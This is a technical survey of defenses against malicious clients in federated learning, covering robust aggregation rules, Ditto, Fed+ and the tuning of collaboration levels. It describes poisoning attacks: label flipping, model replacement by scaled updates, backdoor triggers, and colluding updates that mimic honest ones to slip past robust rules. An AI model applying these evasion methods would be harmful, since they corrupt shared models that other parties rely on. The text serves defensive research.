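# Personalized and clustered federated learning as a defense against malicious clients when honest clients differ

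## Why one shared model serves diverse clients badly when some are malicious

Federated learning lets many parties train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains on its own records, and a coordinating server combines what the clients send back. The standard version produces one global model, which every client uses.

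It is hard to serve all clients well with one shared model because honest clients hold different data (heterogeneity) and some clients may be malicious. Fairly good remedies exist for either problem alone, but they interfere with each other. A server that discards unusual updates to stop attackers also discards updates from honest clients with unusual data. Some researchers have therefore given up the single shared model and train a separate model for each client or group of clients.

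### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the basic algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server sends the global model's current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a short step against the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss (its prediction error) rises fastest. After one or more passes over its data, the client returns the new parameters. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and the average becomes the global model for the next round. A client's update is the change it made to the parameters.

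McMahan and colleagues designed the method for clients whose data do not represent the whole population, and it worked well on such data in their tests. They mentioned clients that send corrupted updates but treated them as out of scope.

### What a malicious client can do

Averaging offers no protection against even one malicious client. An attacker who wants the average of n clients' updates to equal v can send nv minus the sum of the other clients' updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that no rule using a fixed linear combination of the updates can tolerate even one client that can send arbitrary updates.

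Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which a malicious client (a "Byzantine" client in the older language of distributed computing) may send anything, know what the other clients send, and collude. Of n clients, f are malicious, and the server does not know which.

Experiments use more specific attacks, all forms of poisoning, which is the corruption of training through bad data or bad updates. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tests three. In label poisoning, a malicious client runs the proper software on data with false labels. In the second attack, it sends random noise as its update. In model replacement, it scales up a harmful update until it dominates the average.

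Attackers also have different goals. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) separates untargeted attacks, which lower accuracy in general, from targeted ones. The main targeted attack is the backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The theory in the rest of this section bounds how far attackers can push the combined update from the honest average. These bounds are mostly relevant to untargeted attacks, since a backdoor may need only a small push.

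### Four rules and seven clients

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something that a minority cannot drag arbitrarily far. Three such rules recur in this literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the middle of the values received.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbors and returns the single update with the lowest score.

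Suppose seven clients each send a one-number update, and two of the clients may be malicious. Five send 0 and two send 10. The plain mean is about 2.9, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0.

If the two clients that sent 10 are attackers, the honest average is 0 and the three robust rules are right. But those two could just as well be honest clients with unusual data, such as two children's hospitals among general ones, while two of the five clients that sent 0 are attackers. The honest clients then hold three zeros and two tens, which average 4. The robust rules are wrong by 4, while the plain mean is wrong by only 1.1. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. A rule that returned 2 as a compromise would be wrong by 2 either way.

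### Measuring robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this into a definition that much of the later work uses. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any subset S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average over S. In words, the squared error of the aggregate is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every subset of the right size because any of them might be the honest one.

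The seven clients show why κ cannot be zero. If the five zeros are the honest updates, their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return 0. If the honest updates are instead three zeros and two tens, the rule receives the same seven updates and still returns 0. Its squared error is then 16 and the spread is 24, so κ is at least 16/24, or 2/3. Allouah and colleagues use a similar construction to prove the general lower bound on κ, f/(n − 2f), which grows without bound as the attackers approach half of the clients.

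Common rules do worse than this limit, but it is hard to say by how much because the published values of κ are upper bounds, some of them loose (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026, *Byzantine Machine Learning*). The same work defines κ* as the smallest value that works for a given rule, and gives tighter upper and lower bounds for Krum. The table shows the values the formulas give for 17 clients, four of them malicious.

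| Rule | Proved upper bound on κ | Value for n = 17, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 3.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.3 |
| Krum (Bareilles and colleagues) | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.4 |
| Limit for any rule | at least f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 |

For Krum, the corresponding lower bound is 1.6, which leaves a fivefold gap between the bounds. So κ is better for comparing how rules behave as f grows than for predicting a particular system's error. The trimmed mean has the advantage when attackers are few, because its κ approaches zero as their share does, while the κ values for Krum and the median do not.

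*Fixing by Mixing* also introduces nearest neighbor mixing, a step that several later schemes use. Before aggregation, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. This lowers the κ of Krum and the median to the order of f/n.

### The error that training does not remove

The updates matter because of the model they lead to. Let G² bound the spread of the honest clients' gradients: at any setting of the parameters, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most G². More heterogeneity means a larger G². For gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T steps the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at most

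4κG² + 4L(ℒ₀ − ℒ*)/T.

Here L measures how sharply the gradients can change, and ℒ₀ − ℒ* is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term goes to zero as training continues, but the first does not contain T.

The seven-client example shows where this error comes from if each client has the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)², which is smallest when the parameter θ equals that client's own value, 0 or 10. At θ = 0, five of the seven gradients are zero, so the median gradient is zero and further rounds leave θ unchanged. If the two clients with value 10 are honest, the honest clients' average loss is smallest at θ = 4, and its gradient at 0 is −4. The square of that gradient is 16, again 2/3 of the spread of 24, so the error equals κG² with the smallest κ that any rule could have.

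No algorithm can avoid this in general. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that for every algorithm, there is some set of honest clients' losses on which its error is at least on the order of the malicious share times G², however long it runs. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) show in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that ordinary gradient descent with a good enough aggregation rule reaches this minimum error up to a constant factor, provided there are few enough attackers.

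Requiring the same bound G² to hold for all parameter values is a strong assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that least-squares regression can violate it with just two clients holding one data point each. The paper uses a weaker assumption that lets the spread grow with the honest average gradient, up to G² + B²‖∇ℒ‖². This covers many more problems, but it also lowers the limit on the share of attackers that any algorithm can tolerate, from one half to 1/(2 + B²). The limit is a third when B² = 1 and a fifth when B² = 3.

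There is an exception when G is zero and only the B² term remains. The honest gradients then agree at the optimum, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach it if the share of attackers is small enough. They argue that networks with far more parameters than the data require usually meet this condition. That seems plausible when clients hold different kinds of input, since a large network can fit them all. The condition fails when clients want different answers to the same input, as when two people want a phone keyboard to suggest different next words. Personal models have the most to offer in such cases.

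### How large the damage is in practice

Robust aggregation rules can do harm even with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and some digits much rarer than others. When the data was shuffled evenly among clients, every rule reached about 98 percent accuracy. When it was split unevenly, averaging still reached 98.75 percent, but Krum fell to 89.9 percent and the median to 80.4 percent because their models had in effect learned only the common digits.

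The losses are larger with attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* reports the worst result over five attacks on a very uneven split of MNIST, with four malicious clients among 17. Accuracy was 10.2 percent with Krum, 19.5 percent with the median and 27.5 percent with the trimmed mean, where guessing among ten digits would give about 10 percent. Nearest neighbor mixing raised these figures to between 70 and 79 percent, still well below the 98 percent that averaging reached with no attackers. The worst-case theory does not predict this large improvement, because at this size the proved bound on Krum's κ gets worse with mixing.

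Chen and colleagues measured how much the protection lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 honest clients and a trimmed mean set to withstand four attackers. The trimmed mean lowered accuracy from 80.2 to 77.9 percent on nearly uniform data and from 65.6 to 48.5 percent on very uneven data. Without the protection, though, four real attackers reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 10 percent on both kinds of data.

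All of these results measure the global model's average performance, which can hide how badly it serves individual clients. Even if the server recovered the honest average of 4 in the example, that model would suit neither the clients that need 0 nor those that need 10. The shared model is a compromise even without an attacker, and an attack adds an error that also grows with heterogeneity. *Ditto* addresses the two problems together, arguing that fairness across clients and robustness compete when there is only one model.

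### The proposed ways out

The schemes in the following sections all make each client less dependent on the global model. *Ditto* trains a global model w as usual, but also trains a personal model v for each client, which minimizes that client's own loss plus (λ/2)‖v − w‖². The regularization strength λ controls how close v stays to w. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, instead have each client minimize (1 − c) times its own loss plus c times the average loss of the honest clients, where c is the collaboration level. The client can estimate this average only through a robust rule. They advise lowering c as heterogeneity or the number of attackers rises.

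Other schemes change which clients share a model, or which parts of it they share. Clustered methods group clients with nearly the same learning task and train one model per group. A finer version lets each client choose its own peers, so the groups can differ from one client to the next. Partial model-sharing keeps all clients in one federation, but they share only some layers of the network and keep the rest private.

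These schemes arguably move the problem of identifying attackers without solving it. *Ditto* still pulls each client toward a global model that attackers can influence, the mixture still contains a robust aggregate with its κ, and shared layers still need aggregation. Grouping may even make the problem worse. With four attackers among 20 clients, the limit f/(n − 2f) is 1/3. If all four get into a group with five honest clients, the limit rises to 4. With only four honest clients, attackers make up half the group and no guarantee holds. Sorting clients into groups also requires telling attackers apart from honest clients that differ from the rest, which the server could not do, and attackers can imitate honest clients.

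Defenders have two answers, and both have some force. The first is that the lasting error depends on the product κG², so a group whose members hold nearly identical data can tolerate a much larger κ. In the example just given, grouping reduces the error if it cuts G² more than twelvefold, which is hard for a loose grouping but not for a tight one. The second is that a client, unlike the server, has data it can trust. It only has to decide whose updates help on its own task, not who is honest in general.

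The natural baseline for testing both answers is local training, in which each client learns from its own data alone. No other client can poison it, and it requires no compromise between clients. Its weakness is lack of data. A client that estimates an average from m samples with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/m, which only more samples can reduce. Every scheme above includes local training as a limiting case, when λ or c is zero, a group has one member, the list of peers is empty or no layers are shared. The difficulty is knowing when to choose it. Allouah and colleagues conclude that when attackers are present, learning alone is often better if the local task is simple enough. A defense that raises accuracy under attack from 10 to 70 percent has not helped a client that could have reached 80 percent by itself.

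## Personal models held near a shared one: Ditto and its relatives

Ditto gives each client a model between the global model and the one it could train alone. This can serve as a defense because a client can rely less on a corrupted global model without knowing who corrupted it. The protection depends on how close the client's model is held to the global one and how far attackers can move the global model.

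### Two models per client

Li and colleagues set up the problem on two levels. The global model w* minimizes some combination of all the clients' losses, usually their weighted average. Given w*, client k's personal model v minimizes

F_k(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w*‖²,

where F_k is the loss on that client's own data. Influence runs in one direction only: the global model affects the personal models, but they have no effect on it. Some related methods instead pull the personal models toward their own average, so each client's personalization feeds back into everyone else's.

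The solver trains both models in the same round:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model w.
2. Each chosen client trains a copy of w on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. The client then takes several steps on its stored personal model, v ← v − η(∇F_k(v) + λ(v − w)), where η is the step size.
4. It sends back the change to its copy of w. The personal model never leaves the device.
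5. The server combines the changes it receives into the next global model.

Network traffic is therefore the same as for federated averaging, and a designer can swap in another method for steps 2 and 5, including a robust aggregation rule. Each device has to do extra computation and store v between rounds. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, Li and colleagues prove that v converges to its target as fast as w does, up to a constant factor. This convergence does not by itself protect against attackers, because the target depends on w*, which they may have corrupted.

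A simpler solver would finish training the global model before fitting the personal ones. For strongly convex losses, this reaches the same personal model v as alternating between the two. With neural networks, Li and colleagues found that alternating worked better when 20 percent of clients mounted a model-replacement attack. They suggest that the global model often improves for a while before the attack ruins it, so personal models can learn from the early versions. Stopping the global training early could also work, but neither the training loss nor the validation accuracy over all devices clearly showed when to stop.

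### Why an intermediate λ could serve two aims

Li and colleagues measure robustness by the average test accuracy of honest clients under attack, and fairness by how little performance varies among them. The two aims conflict when all clients share one model. Fair training methods give more weight to clients with high losses, which include clients with false labels. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, label poisoning by 20 percent of clients cut the accuracy of one such method from 90.9 to 75.1 percent, while plain averaging lost less than two percentage points. Robust methods can be unfair because they tend to discard rare but informative updates.

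A personal model could ease both problems. A client with unusual data can move its model away from a global model that suits the majority, and any client can do the same when attackers have damaged the global model. But a client whose model moves too far loses the benefit of other clients' data, so the best λ should usually lie between zero and infinity.

Li and colleagues make this precise for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. Each of the K clients has n observations of its own true value, with noise variance σ². The honest clients' true values scatter around a common center with variance τ², which measures heterogeneity. The K_a malicious clients' values scatter around the same center with a larger variance τ_a². The global model w is the plain average of all the clients' local means.

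If x̄ is a client's local mean, its own loss is ½(v − x̄)², so Ditto minimizes ½(v − x̄)² + (λ/2)(v − w)². Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − x̄) + λ(v − w) = 0, and hence

v = (x̄ + λw)/(1 + λ).

The personal model is a weighted average in which the global model has weight λ/(1 + λ). Li and colleagues prove that the λ with the lowest expected error for an honest client is

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / (Kτ² + (K_a/(K − 1))(τ_a² − τ²)).

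Without attackers, the best λ reduces to σ²/(nτ²), the noise in a local mean divided by the variance between clients. The best λ falls when clients have more data, when they differ more, and when attackers are more numerous or more extreme. The same λ also minimizes the variance of the error across honest clients, so within this model one value is best for both fairness and robustness.

With 100 clients, ten observations each, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and no attackers, λ* is 1, and each personal model lies halfway between the local mean and the global model. Its expected squared error is about 0.05, compared with 0.1 for either the local mean or the global model alone. If 20 of the clients are malicious with variance 10, so that their values scatter ten times as widely as the honest ones, the formula gives λ* = 0.1 · 100/(10 + 2), or about 0.83, and the error rises only to 0.055. A client that left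 λ at 1 would do almost as well.

### Attackers who all push the same way

An attack by a fifth of the clients does suspiciously little harm here because the theorem's attackers scatter around the true center, so their errors largely cancel in the average. Actual attackers can agree on a direction, in which case their errors would add up instead.

Suppose the malicious clients behave like honest ones except that each adds b to its value. Under plain averaging w moves by (K_a/K)b, and by the formula for v every honest client's personal model moves by

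λ/(1 + λ) · (K_a/K) · b.

Because b has no upper bound, colluding attackers can do unlimited damage for any fixed λ above zero. The choice of λ only determines what fraction of that damage reaches the client.

Colluding attackers can do more damage than independent ones, even when b is modest. Independent attackers add about K_a·τ_a²/K² to the squared error of w. Attackers who all shift by the same b add K_a²·b²/K², which is K_a times as much when b² equals τ_a². In the example, b = √10 moves the global model by 0.63. A client using the theorem's λ of 0.83 then has an expected squared error of 0.13, which is worse than the 0.1 it would get from its own data alone.

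The client could still gain from collaboration by lowering λ to about 0.2, which would reduce the error to 0.084. An intermediate λ therefore still helps, but the formula no longer gives the right value. That value now depends on b, which the client does not know, and shrinks toward zero as b grows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a simplified set of attacks, and they use experiments to support the broader claim.

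### The experiments of 2021

The two main datasets were Fashion MNIST, split among 500 clients with five of the ten classes each, and FEMNIST, which has handwritten characters in 62 classes from 205 writers, each treated as one client. A random subset of clients used label poisoning, random updates or model replacement. The malicious share went up to 80 percent for the first two attacks. For model replacement, which does more damage per attacker, the maximum was 50 percent on Fashion MNIST and 20 percent on FEMNIST.

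The table gives average test accuracy on honest clients, in percent. Clipping means shortening any update that is longer than the median length.

| Dataset, attack and malicious share | Averaging | Median | Clipping | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, no attack | 91.1 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Label poisoning, 80% | 75.3 | 60.6 | 75.3 | 90.7 |
| Random updates, 80% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
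| Model replacement, 10% | 75.3 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Model replacement, 50% | 27.5 | 72.5 | 47.7 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4 | 73.3 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Label poisoning, 80% | 57.4 | 6.0 | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Random updates, 80% | 63.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Model replacement, 10% | 51.7 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| Model replacement, 15% | 48.7 | 57.3 | 6.0 | 65.0 |

Ditto's advantage is clearest when most clients are attackers. No aggregation rule can guarantee anything in that case, but a client can still rely on its own data. Ditto did less well on FEMNIST against small numbers of attackers using model replacement. Clipping beat it by 11 points when attackers made up 10 percent of clients, and Krum, with 71.9 percent accuracy, beat it by seven points when they made up 15 percent.

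Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 6 points over the strongest robust baseline across all their datasets and attacks. This average combines resistance to attacks with the ordinary advantage of a personal model when clients differ, which local training also has. On StackOverflow, where the task is to predict the tags on users' posts, Ditto reached 31.7 percent with no attackers present, while the global model reached only 15.5 percent. Most of Ditto's lead over robust rules on that dataset therefore comes from personalization.

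The result was the opposite on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with one client per celebrity. At least one robust baseline beat Ditto in seven of the nine attack settings, often by a wide margin. When 20 percent of clients used model replacement, the median reached 87.0 percent and Ditto 68.9 percent. Ditto protects a client by letting its model move away from the global one, so the protection depends on how much the client can learn from its own data. These clients cannot learn the task well from their own photographs, and moving away greatly reduces their accuracy.

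It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from Ditto's particular penalty. Li and colleagues compared Ditto with several other personalization methods when half the clients poisoned their labels. Ditto was best on FEMNIST, at 76.7 percent accuracy, but a method that penalizes changes to the more important parameters came within about a point of it. On CelebA, Ditto reached 72.1 percent, below the 75.6 percent of a meta-learning method, which trains a global model to adapt quickly to each client. All of these methods beat the global model on CelebA, and most did so on FEMNIST. Personalization in general therefore seems to offer some protection, and Ditto is a simple form of it.

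### What choosing λ requires

The results depend heavily on λ. On Fashion MNIST with half the clients using model replacement, accuracy was 87.3 percent at λ = 0.1, 74.0 percent at λ = 1 and 60.6 percent at λ = 2. Without an attack, accuracy was almost two points higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1. The gap was larger on a version of FEMNIST with only five classes per client. When 80 percent of clients sent random updates, accuracy was 94.4 percent at λ = 0.01 and 42.3 percent at λ = 1.

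In the main experiments, each client chose λ from three candidates by measuring accuracy on validation data, which it held out from its own training records. This is sound because no other client can tamper with that data. But the validation set was only 8 percent of a client's records, and clients with fewer than four validation examples used a preset λ.

The candidates also depended on whether the attack was strong, which Li and colleagues assume each device can tell. An attack counted as strong if it was model replacement with updates scaled up more than tenfold, or if more than half of the clients were malicious. Clients typically chose from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under a strong attack, and from 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. For clients with very little validation data, the preset was 0.1 under a strong attack and 1 otherwise. An ordinary client sees neither the other clients' updates nor how many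 clients are malicious, so it is unclear how it could tell whether an attack is strong. A sudden drop in the global model's accuracy on the client's own data might be a clue, but the model can also perform poorly because that data is unusual.

A client would need plenty of validation data to do without this knowledge by trying all the candidates. Three validation examples would not be enough, and clients with little data are the ones that most need help from others.

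Li and colleagues compared their procedure with an ideal one, in which the server knows which clients are honest and picks the best fixed λ for them. The difference was usually small, and the largest shortfall was 4.3 points, on FEMNIST with half the clients sending random updates. But the comparison assumed that the devices judged the attack's strength correctly, and the accuracies at fixed λ suggest that a wrong judgment could reduce accuracy by much more. The candidate lists also omit λ = 0. In the estimation problem, even the smallest value in the main lists, 0.05, would pass on about 5 percent of any shift in the global model.

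### Making the global model harder to move

A natural response to the collusion problem is to keep Ditto's penalty but aggregate the global model robustly. In the estimation example, suppose the server takes the median of the local means and 20 of the 100 clients send arbitrarily high values. The median is then the value that five-eighths of the honest clients fall below, which is only about 0.14 above the center, and a personal model with λ = 1 moves by half of that. More generally, if an (f, κ)-robust rule combines the local means, the error in the global model is at most √κ times the spread of the honest means, and the error in the personal model v is at most λ/(1 + λ) times that. The damage is now bounded, but the bound still grows with heterogeneity.

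Li and colleagues added clipping to Ditto on FEMNIST, using the best fixed λ. Clipping helped in seven of nine settings, most of all under model replacement by 10 percent of clients, where accuracy rose from 69.1 to 81.3 percent. It lowered accuracy under heavy label poisoning, from 76.7 to 76.2 percent when half the clients were malicious and from 67.2 to 64.5 percent when 80 percent were. Clients with false labels do not necessarily send unusually long updates, so clipping may not shrink their updates more than honest ones. Once they are the majority, they also largely determine the median update length, which is the clipping threshold.

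When 15 percent of clients used model replacement, the clipped global model ended at 6 percent accuracy, compared with 49 percent for plain averaging. Oddly, Ditto still did better with the clipped model, reaching 70.7 percent compared with 66.4 percent with plain averaging. The global model's final accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is as an anchor. The personal models may have learned from the clipped model before its accuracy collapsed, or clipping may have kept its parameters from moving far enough to pull the personal models with them.

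On CelebA, Li and colleagues combined Ditto with multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best. This improved Ditto's accuracy in all nine settings, with the largest gain, from 70.8 to 88.5 percent, when 80 percent of clients sent random updates. But under model replacement the combination stayed near 71 percent, while the plain median without personalization reached 87 to 89 percent. Ditto with a robust rule can therefore be less accurate than a better-chosen rule alone.

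### Fed+ and a limit on the pull

Kundu, Wynter and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, introduced Fed+, a family of methods with robust aggregation built in from the start. Each client has just one model, a personal one, which it trains and sends to the server. The server combines these models into a shared one and can use the mean, an approximate coordinate-wise median or an approximate geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the models is smallest. The next round of training then pulls the client's model toward the shared one, but by default the client starts that round from its own last model rather than the shared one.

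Fed+ does not replace clients' models with the aggregate every round, because doing so can make training collapse even without attackers. In a financial portfolio task with no attackers, the replacement caused large jumps in the parameters, and training collapsed under several standard methods. Fed+ avoided these jumps.

For defense, the more important difference from Ditto is how the pull toward the global model changes with distance. Ditto's penalty is a squared distance, so its pull grows in proportion to the distance and is strongest when the global model is badly corrupted. In the geometric-median version of Fed+, the pull grows only until the two models are a distance δ apart and is constant after that. In the estimation problem, with λ again the strength of the penalty, the solution is the same as Ditto's when v ends up within δ of w. Otherwise v is the local mean moved toward w by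 exactly λδ, however far away w is. Even colluding attackers with full control of the shared model could therefore move a client no more than λδ from what it would have learned alone.

The drawback of this protection is that an honest client far from the shared model also gets little help from it. That may be reasonable, since a client so different from the others probably has less to learn from them.

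In a revision that takes account of Ditto, Kundu and colleagues argue that only Fed+ includes robust aggregation in both its definition and its convergence theory. They also point out that Ditto's overall problem can be non-convex even when every client's loss is convex. The point about theory is fair, because the convergence results for Fed+ cover robust aggregation, non-convex losses and clients that complete different amounts of work. In practice the difference is smaller, since Ditto's server can use any aggregation rule.

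Kundu and colleagues tested Fed+ with honest outliers rather than malicious clients, so their experiments do not settle whether it is the better defense. In one test, they split MNIST among 50 clients and reversed black and white in the images of 20 percent of the clients. The geometric-median version of Fed+ reached 91.4 percent accuracy, the mean version 86.7 percent and the coordinate-wise median version 79.4 percent. The best of the other personalized methods reached 85.7 percent. A robust rule can therefore help or hurt honest clients in the same framework, depending on the rule.

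A third way to limit attackers is to restrict what they can send. Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, keep the squared penalty but have each client send a single bit per parameter. Each bit is random, with a higher chance of being +1 the larger the client's change to that parameter. The server estimates the average change from the bits. A malicious client can choose its bits but cannot send a huge number.

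In tests by Lan and colleagues, colluding attackers did more damage than independent ones. On Fashion MNIST with 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, accuracy was 78.2 percent when attackers sent independent random noise and 42.0 percent when they all sent the same values, chosen to make the updates sum to zero. Their explanation, which the estimation problem also suggests, is that noise centered on zero partly cancels in an average but a coordinated push does not. Replacing plain averaging with the geometric median of full updates gave 85.3 percent against the noise and 76.1 percent against the coordinated attack, so limiting the size of each message was a weaker defense than combining the messages robustly. The one-bit method does use far less communication, which was one of its main purposes.

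### How Ditto has fared since

The attacks of 2021, such as random noise and hugely scaled updates, now look crude because they are easy to spot. Newer attacks keep malicious updates within the range of honest ones. Min-Max, for example, chooses an update whose distance from any honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates. This leaves a distance-based rule little basis for rejecting the malicious update, which can deviate further when honest clients differ more.

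*FedCAP*, by a different team (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested Ditto against several untargeted attacks, with 30 percent of clients malicious and a few hundred examples per client. They searched for the best λ between 0.01 and 2. Adding the median or the trimmed mean to Ditto lowered its accuracy in most cases, whereas clipping had mostly raised it on FEMNIST. They explain that these rules fail to remove malicious updates when honest clients differ, which makes the global model less useful for training the personal ones.

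The trimmed mean was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it dropped only half as many values from each end as there were attackers. Attackers who all pushed in the same direction could therefore keep half of their values in the average. The median didn't have this disadvantage but also performed poorly, which fits the losses it causes on uneven data even without an attack.

Combining Ditto with a defense that splits clients into two clusters and discards the smaller one worked better, but accuracy was still about 13 percent below that of FedCAP, the method Li, Wang and colleagues propose. FedCAP also uses Ditto's squared penalty, but it pulls each client toward an average made for that client, which gives more weight to clients with similar updates, and it removes clients whose updates grow abnormally large. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the penalty than against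 pulling every client toward the same model.

In a later and harsher test, *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) included Ditto among nine baselines on five image datasets, four of them medical, with five to eight clients each. Faulty clients added noise to their parameters, reversed the sign of their model or sent random weights. The number of faulty clients rose from one until only one honest client was left. All the baselines had severe problems once more than half of the clients were faulty. On the two tasks that required outlining structures in medical images, the baselines' scores were close to zero.

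This looks inconsistent with the 2021 results, in which Ditto held up well with 80 percent of clients malicious. The federations here are much smaller and the models are different, but λ probably also explains part of the discrepancy. A client that sets λ to zero is immune to all of these faults, so a Ditto model that collapses was probably tied too closely to a ruined global model. In 2021 the clients were told that the attack was strong and chose small values of λ. In Konstantin and colleagues' own method, each client instead uses its validation data to decide which incoming models to accept.

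*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) reports the opposite problem when fine-tuning language models with no attackers. Collaboration helped the worst-served clients, but Ditto lost most of that benefit. On Sentiment140, a collection of short posts, the score for the worst-served client was −0.490 with Ditto and −0.476 with local training. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 improved Ditto's results somewhat, but they stayed close to those of local training.

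In the estimation problem, by contrast, λ = 10 would give the global model a weight of 91 percent. The difference is probably due in part to the curvature of the client's own loss. If that loss is (h/2)(v − x̄)², the weight on the global model is λ/(h + λ), so a given λ has less effect when the curvature h is larger. Values of λ therefore do not carry over from one task to another, and a client has to find its own, often from very few validation examples.

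## Choosing how far to collaborate when aggregation is robust but imperfect

A client that uses Ditto has to find its own λ, and the theory gives little help once attackers collude. Allouah and colleagues use the collaboration level c instead, and give formulas for its best value when attackers may send anything. Client i minimizes

(1 − c) · ℒᵢ(θ) + c · ℒ_H(θ),

where ℒᵢ is its own loss and ℒ_H is the honest clients' average loss. At c = 1 this is ordinary robust federated learning. Raising c gives the client the benefit of more data, but also more of the error of the (f, κ)-robust rule that estimates the gradient of ℒ_H.

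### A federated run for every client

One step of the algorithm for client i goes as follows:

1. The client sends its current personal model to all the others.
2. Each honest client returns the gradient of its own loss at that model. Malicious clients return whatever they like.
3. The client computes its own gradient g and combines all n gradients into a robust estimate R.
4. It moves its model against (1 − c)g + cR. If this takes the model outside the permitted set of parameters, it goes back to the nearest permitted point.

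The algorithm requires a lot of computation because every client needs every other client's gradient, evaluated at its own model. With 20 clients, one step takes 400 gradient computations, compared with 20 for a single shared model. With 600 clients, it takes 360,000. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not communication efficient, and use it mainly to study what collaboration can achieve in principle.

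The algorithm also sends every personal model to the attackers, whereas Ditto keeps each personal model on the client's device. Attackers can therefore tailor a different false gradient to each victim. The proofs cover this case because the definition of κ applies to any set of inputs.

### The best c for estimating a mean

The trade-off is easiest to see when each client estimates the mean of its own distribution from m observations with variance σ². Each client's estimate is (1 − c) times its local mean plus c times a robust aggregate of all clients' local means. This is Ditto's personal model with c = λ/(1 + λ), except that the aggregate is robust.

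Let D² be the squared distance between the client's true mean and the average of the honest clients' true means, and let Δ² be the average of D² over the honest clients. Let s = (1 − 1/(n − f))σ²/m, which is almost the same as the error of a local mean. Allouah and colleagues prove that the client's expected squared error is at most

3 · [σ²/m − 2cs + c²s + c²D² + c²κ(s + Δ²)].

The first three terms inside the brackets are the sampling error, which falls from σ²/m at c = 0 to almost nothing at c = 1. The term c²D² is the error added by moving toward a group whose mean differs from the client's own. The last term, κ times the spread of the honest local means, is the damage attackers can do. That spread includes sampling noise as well as real differences, so attackers can blend in to some extent even when all honest clients have the same distribution.

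The bound is lowest at

c* = s / [(1 + κ)s + D² + κΔ²].

A client should therefore collaborate more when its own estimate is noisy, and less when the client is far from the group or κ is large. If the client is at a typical distance from the group, so that D² = Δ², the best c equals its value without attackers, s/(s + Δ²), divided by 1 + κ.

By default, the simulations have 600 clients with 20 observations each, σ = 15, and true means that vary between clients with a standard deviation of 2. A local mean then has an expected squared error of 11.25, and Δ² is about 4. Without attackers, the best c is 0.74, which corresponds to λ = 2.8, the same value Ditto's formula gives. The table shows how the best c changes for a typical client if κ = f/(n − 2f), the value Allouah and colleagues use.

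| Malicious clients | κ | Best c | Error at best c | Error at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

The errors in the table are the bound without its factor of 3. They are exact when there are no attackers, and otherwise hold if the attack error is uncorrelated with the client's other errors. With 150 attackers, full collaboration is slightly worse than training alone, while the best c halves the error. The factor of 3 comes from a crude step in the proof, but including it raises the guaranteed error with 100 attackers to 13.9, more than the 11.25 the client could get alone.

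The best c also varies between clients. With 100 attackers, it is 0.75 for a client whose true mean equals the honest average and 0.36 for one whose true mean is four units away.

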